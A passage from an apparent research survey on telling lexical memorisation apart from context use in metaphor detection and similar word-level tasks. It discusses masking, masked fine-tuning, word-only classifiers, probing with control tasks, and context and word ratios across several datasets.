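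Replacing each target word with a single mask hides how many tokens the word had. However, it shifts the later tokens when the word had several, and it may distort the encoder's output, since each mask stood for exactly one token in pretraining. The simplest solution is to base the main comparison on words the tokeniser keeps whole. If the experimenter also needs words that the tokeniser splits, a classifier trained only on the number of tokens will show whether length predicts the label.

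### Unfamiliar input

Accuracy may fall after test-time masking partly because fine-tuning did not include masked words. The classification layer was trained only on the vectors of real words, so the model may make mistakes at a mask even when the context contains enough information.

Researchers had been evaluating methods for finding important pixels in images by blanking out those pixels and measuring the fall in a network's accuracy. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) argued that the fall could be due to the altered images being unfamiliar to the network. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with an average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but networks retrained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore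 still contained most of the information needed, and most of the fall was due to unfamiliar input. Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain, in which the experimenter trains a new model on the altered data before measuring accuracy.

In one experiment, Hooker and colleagues created data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. Removing the other 12 quickly lowered the accuracy of the original linear model but not that of retrained ones, and they treated the original model's drop as misleading. However, their formula adds the same source of noise to all 16 features, and by our calculation, a linear model fitted to such data generally uses the 12 uninformative features to cancel that noise. The original model did depend on them, so a drop in accuracy without retraining can be a correct finding about a model even if retraining makes the drop disappear.

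Hase and colleagues argue that when masking a word changes a particular model's answer, the masking did cause the change, but the new answer may depend on accidents of training. Their example is a BERT model fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of single words and then tested on a lone mask. No training example bears on that input, so the answer depends largely on the random seed and the training settings. An experimenter can check for this effect by fine-tuning several models with different seeds. If the models agree on normal sentences but differ widely on masked ones, the masked score is weak evidence of what they learned from the data.

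The objection is weaker for a single hidden word than for a photograph with 90% of its pixels missing. Masking one token in a 20-token sentence hides 5% of the input, and BERT's pretraining masked about 12%. The encoder should therefore be able to process the sentence, unless fine-tuning has degraded its handling of masks. But the objection still has to be addressed, because the classification layer takes its vector from the masked position.

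Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, fine-tuned one model on both normal and masked inputs. They left half of the examples in each training batch unchanged. For each of the others, they drew a masking rate between 0% and 100% at random and masked each token with that probability. They also put a normal and a masked copy of every example in the validation set, so that the version of the model they kept would handle both.

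They tested this recipe on two sizes of RoBERTa, using 16 datasets and five random seeds. On average, it did not lower scores on normal input, but the models needed up to about twice as many passes through the training data. Masking all the training examples instead of half lowered the scores and often made training unstable. Even with half masked, some runs of the larger model on two synthetic datasets failed to converge.

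To check that the models could handle masks, Madsen and colleagues masked every token in the test input. This leaves only the length of the text, so a model should do about as well as a rule that always gives the most common label. That rule is right 51% of the time on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled by sentiment, and 62% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. The smaller RoBERTa scores 94% and 80% on unmasked input. On fully masked input, models with ordinary fine-tuning scored below the rule, while those fine-tuned with masks matched it.

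A model can score below such a rule by giving every masked input the less common label. Such defaults can also seriously distort F1. A model that labels every masked input "metaphorical" still reaches the F1 floor, while one that labels them all "literal" has an F1 of 0. Researchers who use test-time masking should therefore also report how often the model predicts each label.

Madsen and colleagues added a statistical test that compares the model's internal vectors for masked test inputs with those for validation inputs. Only the models fine-tuned with masks passed it consistently. A model with ordinary fine-tuning did better on BoolQ than on other datasets, perhaps because BoolQ's 7,542 training examples were too few to make it forget the mask token. A model passes when the test finds no difference between the two sets of vectors, which does not prove that the masked inputs were familiar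 to it.

For a context-only test, the experimenter can simplify the recipe by masking just the target word in half of the training examples. The full and context-only scores then come from one model trained on both kinds of sentence. But this training may make the model use context more than it otherwise would. The result would then apply to the specially trained model, and ordinary fine-tuning might still produce one that memorises.

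Hase and colleagues found that masked fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a great deal. They added a copy of each training example with most of its tokens removed. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on inputs with missing tokens. When they then removed the tokens that a search had identified as most important, these models lost up to 24 points less confidence in their original answers than ordinary models did. Hase and colleagues attribute this to the input being more familiar, but a model that had learned to rely less on those tokens would behave the same way. For word labelling, an experimenter can compare performance on exposed and held-out words in normal sentences. If the gap is smaller after masked fine-tuning than after ordinary fine-tuning, masking has reduced the memorisation that the test was meant to measure.

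In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) limit how much of the input they mask during fine-tuning and never mask a larger share in testing. To evaluate this method, they added increasing amounts of noise to a good explanation of a model's decisions, so they knew how the noisier versions should rank. Their method recovered the ranking of image explanations better than remove-and-retrain or masking without retraining. On SST-2, however, masking without retraining already ranked the explanations almost perfectly. This suggests that the unfamiliarity of masked input is sometimes a minor problem for text, although the model in that experiment was an LSTM that classified whole sentences.

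Zheng and colleagues also warn that retraining can leak the label. A method that selects important features may select different ones for each class, and a retrained model can then learn to predict the class from the pattern of missing features. Hiding the target word avoids most of this risk because the task already specifies which word to label. The label could still leak, mainly through the number of masks.

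In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, presented at a workshop in 2026), Song, Cha and Seo point out that a retrained model's score depends on how much information about the label remains in the altered data, which need not reflect what the original model used. They blurred the maps that rank pixels by importance before using them to remove pixels. Blurring cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the benchmark score in 74 of 81 comparisons with one filter and 76 with another. The experiments used only images, but retraining on masked text has the same limitation.

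Extra masks in the input can make even a model trained mainly on masked text less accurate. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) found this in diffusion language models, which write text by filling in masks. Further training reduced the effect but slightly lowered performance. A test that hides one word uses far fewer masks, so the effect there may be small.

*Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a control that helps measure how much the presence of a mask affects the score. The researchers studied whether metaphors in harmful training data help bad behaviour spread from one subject to another, masking the metaphors and, for comparison, the same number of random tokens. In a context-only test, the experimenter could similarly mask a different word and leave the target visible. If the score barely changes, the mere presence of a mask is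 not the problem. This control can't detect problems at the target position itself, because the classification layer still reads a real word's vector there.

### Guessing the hidden word

Pretraining with masks also creates the opposite problem. The encoder has learned to fill gaps, so its vector at a mask still contains information about which words would fit, even though the word itself is hidden. *Modelling General Properties of Nouns by Selectively Averaging Contextualised Embeddings* (Li, Bouraoui and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with Wikipedia sentences in which the word *bananas* is masked.

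| What the sentence says about the hidden word | BERT's first five guesses |
|---|---|
| It is a popular fruit that people eat worldwide. | they, bananas, citrus, apples, grapes |
| Small farmers and large landholders both grow it. | they, these, crops, fields, potatoes |
| It goes into banoffee pie with cream and toffee. | cheese, sugar, butter, apples, eggs |

The hidden word in the sentence about a popular fruit is predictable, and BERT's second prediction is correct. Many words would fit the sentence about farmers, and BERT's predictions indicate little more than that the hidden word is a crop. Anyone who knows the dessert can easily complete the pie sentence, but *bananas* is not among BERT's first ten predictions. Experimenters should therefore measure predictability with the model rather than rely on their own judgement.

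The vector at a mask can be informative even when the exact word is hard to guess. Li, Bouraoui and colleagues averaged these vectors over up to 500 sentences per noun and trained classifiers to sort the nouns into 25 broad categories, such as animals and plants. The classifiers' mean average precision, a measure of how well they rank the right nouns first, was 66.5% with the nouns hidden and 45.6% with them visible. But on a standard test of word similarity, the vectors from hidden nouns did worse, with a correlation of 0.609 against 0.709 for visible nouns. Masking seems to preserve a word's general category better than the details that distinguish it from similar words. A vector from one sentence will contain less information than an average over hundreds, but a rough category may be enough to borrow a label from a similar verb.

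Guessing can make lexical memorisation look like context use. Consider the sentence "She told a joke to … the ice", with *break* hidden. Suppose that the encoder gives *break* a probability of 0.9, and that the model has learned that *break* is metaphorical in 92% of its training examples and verbs overall in 28%. It could combine its guesses with these remembered shares:

0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.28 ≈ 0.86.

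The model would correctly answer "metaphorical" by using the memorised usual label of the hidden word. In "They … it yesterday", suppose that *found*, *sent*, *changed* and *collected* each have a probability of 0.25. Their lemmas are metaphorical in 49%, 19%, 55% and 14% of the training examples, so the average is 0.34 and the model would answer "literal" whichever verb the writer used. Memorised labels help much less here because the context does not identify the verb.

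The general form of this calculation is

*P*(metaphorical | context) = Σ *P*(*w* | context) × *m*(*w*),

where the sum runs over possible words *w*, and *m*(*w*) is the remembered share of metaphorical uses. If *break* is held out, the model has no *m*(*break*) to use, although it may still have labels for similar verbs. A high context-only score is therefore better evidence of context use on held-out words than on exposed ones.

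To check how much guessing the hidden word contributes, the experimenter can group the test sentences by how predictable that word is. The experimenter gives the pretrained model, before fine-tuning, each sentence with the target masked and records the probability of the hidden word. This probability is the sum over all forms of the lemma, because a label remembered for *break* also applies to *broke*. Words of several tokens need separate treatment, since the model predicts only one token per mask. The experimenter then groups the sentences using the same probability cut-offs for exposed and held-out words, and computes the context-only score and its floor in each group.

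If the model guesses the hidden word and recalls its label, exposed words should score higher than held-out words in the predictable sentences, and the gap should shrink in the open ones. If both scores rise equally with predictability, the predictable sentences probably just contain clearer clues. A score well above the floor in the least predictable group suggests that the model can label from context without identifying the word.

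Even when the model gives the exact word a low probability, it may still predict a similar one. It might predict *hit* where the writer used *bash*, and apply the label it learned for *hit*. For a stricter comparison, the experimenter can use the formula above, taking *P*(*w* | context) from the pretrained model and *m*(*w*) from the training data, and label each sentence "metaphorical" when the sum exceeds a threshold chosen on the validation set. If the context-only score is no better than this rule's score, guessing words and applying their memorised labels is enough to explain it.

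Both checks measure what an encoder could infer before fine-tuning, which may be more than the fine-tuned model does infer. They also need large test sets. Kurtyigit and colleagues have 600 held-out and 300 exposed sentences, so each of three equal groups would contain 200 held-out and 100 exposed sentences. We calculate that, at an accuracy of around 75%, a gap of up to about 10 points between exposed and held-out words in one group could be due to chance. The true margin is probably wider, because sentences that share a verb are not independent.

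## Training a classifier on the word alone

The simplest kind of word knowledge is how often each word was metaphorical in training. A model also has information about how a word resembles other words, and the classifier in the word-only test can use both.

### From embedding to label

Kurtyigit and colleagues took the input embeddings of their training verbs from the fine-tuned model and trained a logistic regression to predict the labels. This is about the simplest classifier available. It computes

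*P*(metaphorical) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*e* + *b*))),

where *e* is the embedding and training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b*. They then applied it to the exposed and the held-out verbs. The held-out verbs have to be missing from this classifier's training data as well as from fine-tuning.

The embedding must come from the token table. Some libraries use "layer 0" for the vectors after the model has added position information, which differ for the same word at different positions. RoBERTa's vocabulary also has separate tokens for a word with and without a capital letter or a preceding space, so the experimenter should look up the word exactly as it appears in the sentence.

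A word that the tokeniser splits has several embeddings, which experimenters usually average. The average can represent the word poorly, because a piece such as the *ed* in *unraveled* also occurs in many unrelated verbs. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, compared whole-word embeddings with averaged pieces on analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to what?". The whole-word embeddings did markedly better in every model. A low word-only score on split words may therefore result from the averaging, so the experimenter should report those words separately.

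Fine-tuning can also change the embeddings. If it moved the embeddings of mostly metaphorical verbs closer together, the classifier would benefit from labels the full model had already learned. Repeating the test with the pretrained model's embeddings shows how much of the score depends on these changes.

The experimenter must also choose how strongly to penalise large weights. A stronger penalty pushes the classifier away from fitting individual words and towards patterns that many words share. If the experimenter picks the penalty using validation sentences with words from the training set, the choice will favour memorising. To measure transfer to new words, the validation words should also be new.

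Each word form has a fixed embedding, so the classifier gives it the same label in every sentence. This limits the classifier's score when words have mixed labels. By our calculation, a classifier that gives each verb one label can reach an F1 of at most 0.71 on Kurtyigit and colleagues' exposed sentences and 0.74 on the held-out ones, while always answering "metaphorical" gives 0.66 and 0.67. Their classifier scored 0.689 on the exposed sentences and 0.551 on the held-out ones. Accuracy has a wider range on these sets, from about 50% for a constant answer to about 70% for the best label per verb. Different inflections of a verb can receive different labels, which raises these limits slightly.

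### Other word-only models

The main options for a word-only classifier are a lookup table, a classifier trained on word vectors from outside the model, and an encoder fine-tuned on bare words. Each has access to different information.

| Word-only model | What it can use | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table of usual labels | Labels of the same word in training | Has only a default answer for new words |
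| Logistic regression on the model's input embeddings | Labels of the same word and of similar words | Finds only linear patterns; handles split words badly |
| Logistic regression on independent word vectors | The same, with similarity measured in another body of text | Says little about the model under study |
| Encoder fine-tuned on the bare word | Non-linear patterns, and how the pieces of a word combine | A new model, working on unusual input |

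*Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions* (Agarwal, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tested three word-only classifiers on labelling names as people, places or organisations. The independent vectors came from GloVe, which derives one vector per word from the words near it in a large text collection. On CoNLL, a standard set of news articles, the F1 scores were 67.7 for the lookup table, 77.2 for logistic regression on GloVe and 80.3 for BERT fine-tuned on single words.

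Agarwal and colleagues note that a classifier treats a new name as familiar if its vector is close to those of names in the training data. How well this works depends on the text used to train the vectors. In an earlier experiment they cite, vectors trained only on a small labelled dataset placed *france* next to *persuade*, *faw*, *blackstock* and *giorgi*, while vectors trained on Wikipedia and news placed it next to *austria*, *belgium*, *germany* and *italy*. A classifier that uses the second set and has learned that *italy* is a place will probably classify *france* correctly too.

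For BERT, each word kept its label frequencies from the training data, so a word usually labelled as a person but sometimes as a place appeared with both labels in the same proportions. The encoder can then learn a word's usual label, as the lookup table does, and can also use all its layers to work out what an unfamiliar word might be. Its score is therefore the best estimate of how well the word alone predicts the label, but a high score does not show that the information was already available in the input embeddings.

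### Memory and word meaning

A lookup table can only remember. An embedding identifies the word, which makes memorising possible, but it also places the word near similar ones.

A word's placement among the input embeddings can reflect its meaning, word class or ending. In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) used an algorithm to sort the 50,265 input embeddings of RoBERTa-base into 200 groups of nearby vectors, then inspected the groups by hand. They list 67 groups as the clearer examples of shared meaning. One has *destroyed*, *arrested*, *attacked*, *defeated* and *detained* at its centre, and another has *split*, *divided*, *separated*, *separating* and *divide*. Other groups share a word class or an ending such as *-ing*, and 59 contain only symbols and fragments of words.

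A word-only score above the floor on held-out words is therefore evidence of transferable word meaning, not of memorisation. "Meaning" here includes grammar and spelling, which the groups also reflect. For example, if past-tense verbs were metaphorical more often than others, a classifier could use the ending *-ed* without any information about what the verb means.

A score near the floor is harder to interpret. The embeddings may lack the relevant information, the training data may have too few words for the classifier to find it, or the pattern may be one that a linear classifier cannot represent. Kurtyigit and colleagues conclude from their low held-out score that verb-level information does not support generalisation. Their result shows this only for a logistic regression on that model's input embeddings. A stronger classifier, or the encoder itself, might find a pattern that the logistic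 regression missed.

A logistic regression can memorise many words' labels when the vectors are long. RoBERTa base embeddings have 768 numbers each, so a linear classifier with a constant term can fit any assignment of two labels to 769 words, barring unusual coincidences in their positions. On a dataset like TroFi, with 50 verbs, it could therefore store every verb's usual label without learning anything that applies to other verbs. Kurtyigit and colleagues' training data contain over two thousand lemmas, so a classifier trained on them with vectors of this length is more likely to use what similar verbs have in common.

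### Seen and unseen words

*Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* measures how much a classifier gains from having seen a word in training. The study trained classifiers to predict each Czech word's part of speech from the encoder vectors of a Czech-to-English translation network. Such classifiers are called probes because researchers use them to find out what information a network's vectors contain. The study compared a linear probe with a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that here had one hidden layer of 512 units. Each cell below gives the percentage accuracy on seen words, then on unseen words.

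| Training sentences | Static vectors, linear | Static vectors, MLP | Contextual vectors, linear | Contextual vectors, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98.5, 74.3 | 98.5, 76.6 | 90.5, 87.3 | 97.7, 93.3 |
| 1,000 | 97.0, 82.8 | 97.7, 89.8 | 94.7, 93.9 | 96.8, 94.9 |
| 30,000 | 93.5, 88.0 | 98.4, 94.2 | 95.8, 95.9 | 97.7, 96.1 |

Across the study's seven training sizes, accuracy was 4.1 to 24.1 points higher on seen words than on unseen words with static vectors, and 0 to 4.4 points higher with contextual ones. The 24.1-point gap is among the least certain, because accuracy on unseen words varied widely across the ten repetitions with 50 training sentences.

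With static vectors, the gap between seen and unseen words shrank as the training data grew, mainly because the probes got better at unseen words. The linear probe also got worse at seen words, possibly because there were too many to fit each one separately, although the words being compared also change with the amount of data.

The study's statement that memorisation is more pronounced with the stronger classifier holds for contextual vectors, but with static vectors the linear probe had the larger gap at every training size. At 30,000 sentences, the two probes differed by 6 points on unseen words despite using the same vectors, so some of the linear probe's failure on new words was due to the probe itself. The same could be true of a logistic regression that fails on held-out verbs.

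These results may not carry over to metaphor. Part of speech is closely tied to the word itself, so a static vector is enough for most cases. The method also selects mainly rare words, because a word counts as seen or unseen only if all its training sentences fall in the same half of the data. A word that appears in ten sentences has about a one in a thousand chance of being classed as seen. The encoder also never received part-of-speech labels. The small gap for contextual vectors shows that the probe memorised little, but fine-tuning trains the encoder on the task's labels too, so the encoder could memorise them.

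### Random labels as a control

Another way to test how much a classifier can memorise is to train it on labels that it can only memorise. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) chose a random part of speech for each word in the vocabulary and gave that label to every occurrence of the word. *Walk*, for example, might be labelled a preposition everywhere. They then trained the same kind of probe on these labels. At best, the probe can recall the label of every word that occurred in training, and its accuracy on other words should be at chance.

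A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On vectors from the first layer of ELMo, a pretrained model older than BERT, a linear probe reached 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task's random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, because it was much better at memorising but barely better at the real task. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 cut its control accuracy to 80.6% and lowered its accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Dropout, a common method against overfitting that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not reliably raise selectivity.

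Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one for part-of-speech tagging, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents selectivity as a baseline for probes. But a high control score shows only that a probe can memorise. The probe may still rely on a general pattern when the real labels offer one. For this reason, *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* compares probe performance on seen and unseen words using the original labels.

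The control score also depends on the vectors. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the vectors came from a model with random weights. Hewitt and Liang found that the linear probe's control accuracy was 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% (our calculation) on its second, while its accuracy on real parts of speech was 97.2% and 96.6%. They suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so the probe has to rely more on other information.

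*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task removes ambiguity by giving each word a single label. This matters for metaphor because a word-only classifier can't do much better than chance on a verb like *find*, which is evenly divided between literal and metaphorical uses. In a control task, *find* would always have the same label, so the classifier could get every instance right. Selectivity could then be negative even if the classifier had learned something general about verbs.

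An experimenter can keep the ambiguity by randomly swapping the verbs' shares of metaphorical examples. *Expect* might receive *break*'s share of 92%, and each example of *expect* would then be labelled metaphorical with 92% probability. Swapping between verbs of similar frequency keeps the overall proportion of labels similar. If the classifier then did better on held-out verbs with the real labels than with the swapped ones, the difference would reflect a link between labels and embeddings.

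*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. A general rule takes fewer bits than a separate label for each word. The paper argues that this measure removes the need to tune a probe for selectivity.

### Word identity inside the model

A fine-tuned model predicts the label from the contextual vector, so it can apply a memorised label only if the top layer contains information about the word or its usual label. Li and Subramani trained probes to recover a word's lemma from different layers of 25 pretrained models. The table gives the linear probe's accuracy on English for three encoders and three decoders (models that read text from left to right).

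| Model | First layer | A quarter of the way up | Halfway | Three quarters | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 85.8% | 77.3% | 66.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| BERT-Large | 89.6% | 82.0% | 73.7% | 58.5% | 53.1% |
| DeBERTa-v3-Large | 91.4% | 80.5% | 67.3% | 48.2% | 30.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 94.4% | 81.7% | 69.4% | 79.2% | 72.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 86.4% | 79.4% | 79.6% | 81.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.6% | 95.2% | 76.9% | 80.8% | 78.1% |

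In the encoders, the lemma became steadily harder to recover through the layers, but an MLP still recovered 62.9% of lemmas from BERT-Base's last layer. Inflection, such as whether a verb is in the past tense, remained easy to recover, with the linear probe scoring above 93% throughout all three encoders.

The linear probe is imperfect even in the first layer, where the vectors have mixed little or not at all with the context. It missed the lemma of about one word in seven there for BERT-Base, and most of these errors were on rare lemmas. Li and Subramani also represented a split word by its last piece, which may contain little information about the lemma.

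They found low selectivity for lemmas, between 9 and 13 points in BERT-Base, and take this as a sign that the probe relied on surface correlations. But a word's form nearly always determines its lemma, so recovering the lemma mostly means memorising which lemma goes with each form. A control task that assigns a random label to each form requires similar memorisation, so one would expect only a small difference between the two tasks.

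*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* found a pattern like Gemma-2-2B's in newer decoders and in models trained to compare texts. Its probes identified the exact token most easily in the early layers and least easily around the middle. Accuracy then partly recovered before falling again near the end. Errors driven by shared words were also most common in the middle layers. A model can therefore be strongly influenced by particular words in layers where a linear probe has trouble identifying them.

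Neither study tested encoders fine-tuned to label words. Fine-tuning could train the lower layers, where the word is easy to identify, to turn *break* into a signal for "metaphorical". The upper layers would only have to pass that signal on. A probe might then fail to recover *break* from the last layer, even if the model's answer depended entirely on that verb.

### When the task requires knowing the word

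Some of what a model remembers about a word is necessary for the task. Hall Maudslay and Teufel (2022) argue in *Metaphorical Polysemy Detection* that a conventional metaphor is a property of a word sense, which is one of the meanings a dictionary lists for a word. *Adopt* has a literal sense for taking a child into a family and a metaphorical one for choosing a policy. The sense determines the label. A model has to use the context to identify the sense, but it also has to have learned that the policy sense is metaphorical, which is a fact about the word.

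They write this as a sum over the senses *s* of the target word:

*P*(metaphorical | sentence) = Σ *P*(metaphorical | *s*) × *P*(*s* | sentence).

The usual label in a lookup table comes from almost the same sum, but with *P*(*s* | sentence) replaced by *P*(*s* | word), which is how common each sense of the word is in the training data. Suppose that 80% of the training examples of *adopt* have a metaphorical sense. For "They adopted a baby", a model that uses the sentence might give the literal sense a probability of 0.95 and the metaphorical ones 0.05 in total, and correctly answer "literal". A model that relies on the usual label still gives "metaphorical" a probability of 0.8. Both models have learned which senses of *adopt* are metaphorical, but only the first uses the sentence to choose a sense.

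To test whether MelBERT, a leading metaphor detector at the time, identifies senses correctly, Hall Maudslay and Teufel ran it on a corpus in which annotators had marked each word's sense. MelBERT gave contradictory labels to 31.8% of the senses that occurred more than once. It labelled *adopted* metaphorical in a sentence about adopting a principle and literal in one about a government programme, although the sense was the same. These contradictions are evidence against pure lexical memorisation, which would give *adopted* the same label every time. Context influenced MelBERT's answers, but sometimes led to the wrong label.

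Designers of metaphor detectors often assume that a word's static embedding represents its basic meaning, which they can compare with its meaning in the sentence. Hall Maudslay and Teufel point out that the embedding mostly reflects the word's most frequent sense, which is often not the basic one. If a verb usually has an abstract, metaphorical sense, its embedding may lie near those of other abstract verbs. A word-only classifier could then label the verb correctly without any information about its literal meaning, even if the verb was held out of training.

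Researchers trained a model to judge which senses of a word are metaphorical from the word and its dictionary definition. On words from a large list of conventional metaphors, they measured how well the model ranked a word's metaphorical senses above its literal ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.78, but only 0.64 on words missing from the training data. What it learned about senses therefore transferred only partly to new words, even with a definition.

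The approach works less well for novel metaphors, such as "The government torpedoed the housing bill", because no dictionary lists the sense. Combined with a system that identifies senses, the model had an F1 of 0.659 on conventional metaphors, compared with 0.626 for MelBERT. With novel metaphors included, the two were about equal, at 0.631 for the model and 0.638 for MelBERT.

When *adopt* is held out of training, the model can't learn from labelled examples either the word's usual label or which of its senses are metaphorical. A model that identified the sense perfectly from context could still do worse on held-out words, because it would have to work out for itself whether that sense counts as a metaphor.

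## Comparing the full, context-only and word-only scores

Suppose a model labels 80% of test sentences correctly, or 70% with the target word hidden, and a word-only classifier labels 65% correctly. How much the context and the word contribute depends on the floor, which is the score from always giving the most common label. If the two labels are equally common, the floor is 50%, and context alone accounts for 20 of the model's 30 points above it. If 65% of the sentences have the same label, context alone accounts for only 5 of 15 points, and the word-only classifier does no better than the floor.

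### The context and word ratios

Liu, McCarthy and Korhonen (2022), in *Measuring Context-Word Biases in Lexical Semantic Datasets*, express this comparison as two ratios. If *F* is the score on the full input, *C* the context-only score, *W* the word-only score and *L* the label-only score, then

context ratio = (*C* − *L*) / (*F* − *L*)

word ratio = (*W* − *L*) / (*F* − *L*).

The floor is the label-only score, which comes from a model trained with the whole input masked. That model can learn only how common each label is. In the example above, a floor of 50% gives a context ratio of 0.67 and a word ratio of 0.5.

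A ratio near 0 means that the partial input was no more useful than no input. A ratio near 1 means that the model did about as well with the partial input as with the full input, however good or bad its full-input score was. A ratio above 1 means that the model did better with part of the input hidden, either because the hidden part had made its predictions worse or by chance.

The ratios become unstable when the full model scores only slightly above the floor. With a full score of 55%, a floor of 50% and a context-only score of 53%, the context ratio is 0.6, but a two-point error in the context-only score could change it to 0.2 or 1.0. Experimenters should therefore report the raw scores as well.

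The two ratios need not add up to 1. If nearly every sentence with *break* is metaphorical, and objects such as *silence* also give the answer away, the word and the context are redundant. Either is enough, so both ratios can be close to 1. The opposite happens when the word and the context are informative only together. Take four sentences in which a lawyer dismantles or coaxes an engine or a witness:

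| | the engine | the witness |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyer dismantled … | literal | metaphorical |
| The lawyer coaxed … | metaphorical | literal |

Each verb and each object appears in one literal sentence and one metaphorical sentence. A model given only the verb, or only the rest of the sentence, can score at most 50%. Both ratios are then 0, even though a model given the whole sentence can label all four sentences correctly.

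To interpret the sum of the ratios, we can divide the full model's gain over the floor into four shares: what only the word provides (*w*), what only the context provides (*c*), what either provides alone (*r*, for redundant) and what only the two together provide (*j*, for joint). The word ratio is then *w* + *r* and the context ratio is *c* + *r*. Since the four shares add up to 1, the sum of the ratios is 1 + *r* − *j*. A sum above 1 means that more of the information is redundant than joint. A sum of 1 could mean that there is neither kind, or equal amounts of both. This division assumes that extra input never lowers the score, so it does not apply when a ratio exceeds 1.

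### Ratios for BERT on word-meaning and entity-linking tasks

Liu and colleagues calculated the ratios for eleven datasets. They used masked retraining, fine-tuning separate BERT models on full sentences, on sentences with the target masked, and on the target alone. For medical text they used a version of BERT pretrained on medical articles. Because the models were trained separately, the ratios describe what a model can learn from each part, which may differ from what the model trained on full sentences uses.

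The table gives their averages over three runs on validation data for ten of the datasets. The sums are our calculation.

| Dataset | Task | Context ratio | Word ratio | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiC | Decide whether a word means the same in two sentences | 1.055 | 0.473 | 1.528 |
| MCL-WiC | The same, with other data | 0.864 | 0.122 | 0.986 |
| WiC-TSV | Decide whether a word's use fits a given definition and category | 0.890 | 0.266 | 1.156 |
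| AM2iCo | Decide whether an English and a Chinese word mean the same in their sentences | 0.768 | 0.665 | 1.433 |
| Sense disambiguation | Choose among the target word's own senses | 0.874 | 0.346 | 1.220 |
| Sense retrieval | Find the right sense among all those in a dictionary | 0.237 | 0.648 | 0.885 |
| AIDA | Link a name to its Wikipedia page | 0.241 | 0.910 | 1.151 |
| Wiki | The same, with sentences from Wikipedia | 0.308 | 0.946 | 1.254 |
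| WikiMed | The same, for medical topics | 0.447 | 1.024 | 1.471 |
| COMETA | Link a medical term on Reddit to a clinical vocabulary | 0.028 | 1.017 | 1.045 |

On the three English word-in-context datasets (WiC, MCL-WiC and WiC-TSV), BERT gained at least 86% as much from context alone as from the full input. A ratio near 1 means only that seeing the target word helped little, so it can occur even when BERT has not solved the task. On WiC, for example, BERT's context-only accuracy was 65%, where guessing gives 50%.

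The two sense tasks show how much the ratios depend on the form of the question. Both use the same training and test sentences. In sense disambiguation, the model receives a list of the target word's senses, which reveals most of what masking the word hides. In sense retrieval, the model has to search all of WordNet, a large English dictionary database, and without the target word it has little information to narrow the search. The context ratio is 0.874 in the first task and 0.237 in the second. A context ratio can therefore be high because the task supplies the masked word in another form.

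The eleventh dataset, the German part of XL-WiC, had a word ratio of 0.903. Both sentences in each pair contain the same target word, so the task was designed to require context to tell whether the word's meaning changes. But on average, 87% of a word's training examples had the same label, so BERT could learn that label through lexical memorisation.

In entity linking, which matches a name or term in a text to an entry in a reference work, the word alone was nearly always enough. On the test sets, the word ratio was 1.021 for WikiMed and 1.012 for COMETA, so the models did slightly better without the context. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a sentence about orchids mentions both *Miltonia* and *Miltoniopsis*, and the model had to link *Miltoniopsis*. It chose the entry for *Miltonia* when given the full sentence, but the correct entry when given only the target word.

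They conclude that context can harm performance in medical entity linking, but the ratios are weak evidence of harm. On the validation data, the standard deviation between runs was 0.022 for WikiMed and 0.034 for COMETA, which is about as large as the amount by which the ratios exceeded 1, or larger. With RoBERTa, the word ratio was 0.996 on WikiMed and 1.178 on COMETA. It is safer to conclude that context added almost nothing.

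The likely reason is that medical terms are rarely ambiguous. Liu and colleagues measured ambiguity by the entropy of each word's labels in the training data, which is 0 if the word always has the same label. The average was 0.210 for the sense data, 0.060 for Wiki, 0.044 for AIDA, 0.026 for WikiMed and 0.001 for COMETA. The word ratio generally rises as the average entropy falls. Experimenters can calculate this entropy before training any model, and a very low value suggests that the dataset can't test whether a model uses context.

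### People given the same partial input

A high context-only score could mean that the model learned a shortcut or that the task is easy without the target word. Liu and colleagues gave people the same partial input on four of the datasets to separate these explanations. The clearest comparison comes from AM2iCo, whose designers added examples that penalise models for relying on context alone. The scores are percentages, and we calculated the ratios with a floor of 50%.

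| | Context only | Word only | Full input | Context ratio | Word ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 69 | 68.5 | 87.9 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| BERT | 66 | 61 | 71 | 0.76 | 0.52 |

With both the word and its context, people scored 18.9 points above their better partial score, and BERT scored 5 points above its own. Liu and colleagues conclude that BERT's greatest weakness is combining the two. In the simple model above, the ratios for people add up to about 1, so redundant and joint information roughly balance. BERT's ratios add up to about 1.29, which suggests that it gained much less than people did from the combination.

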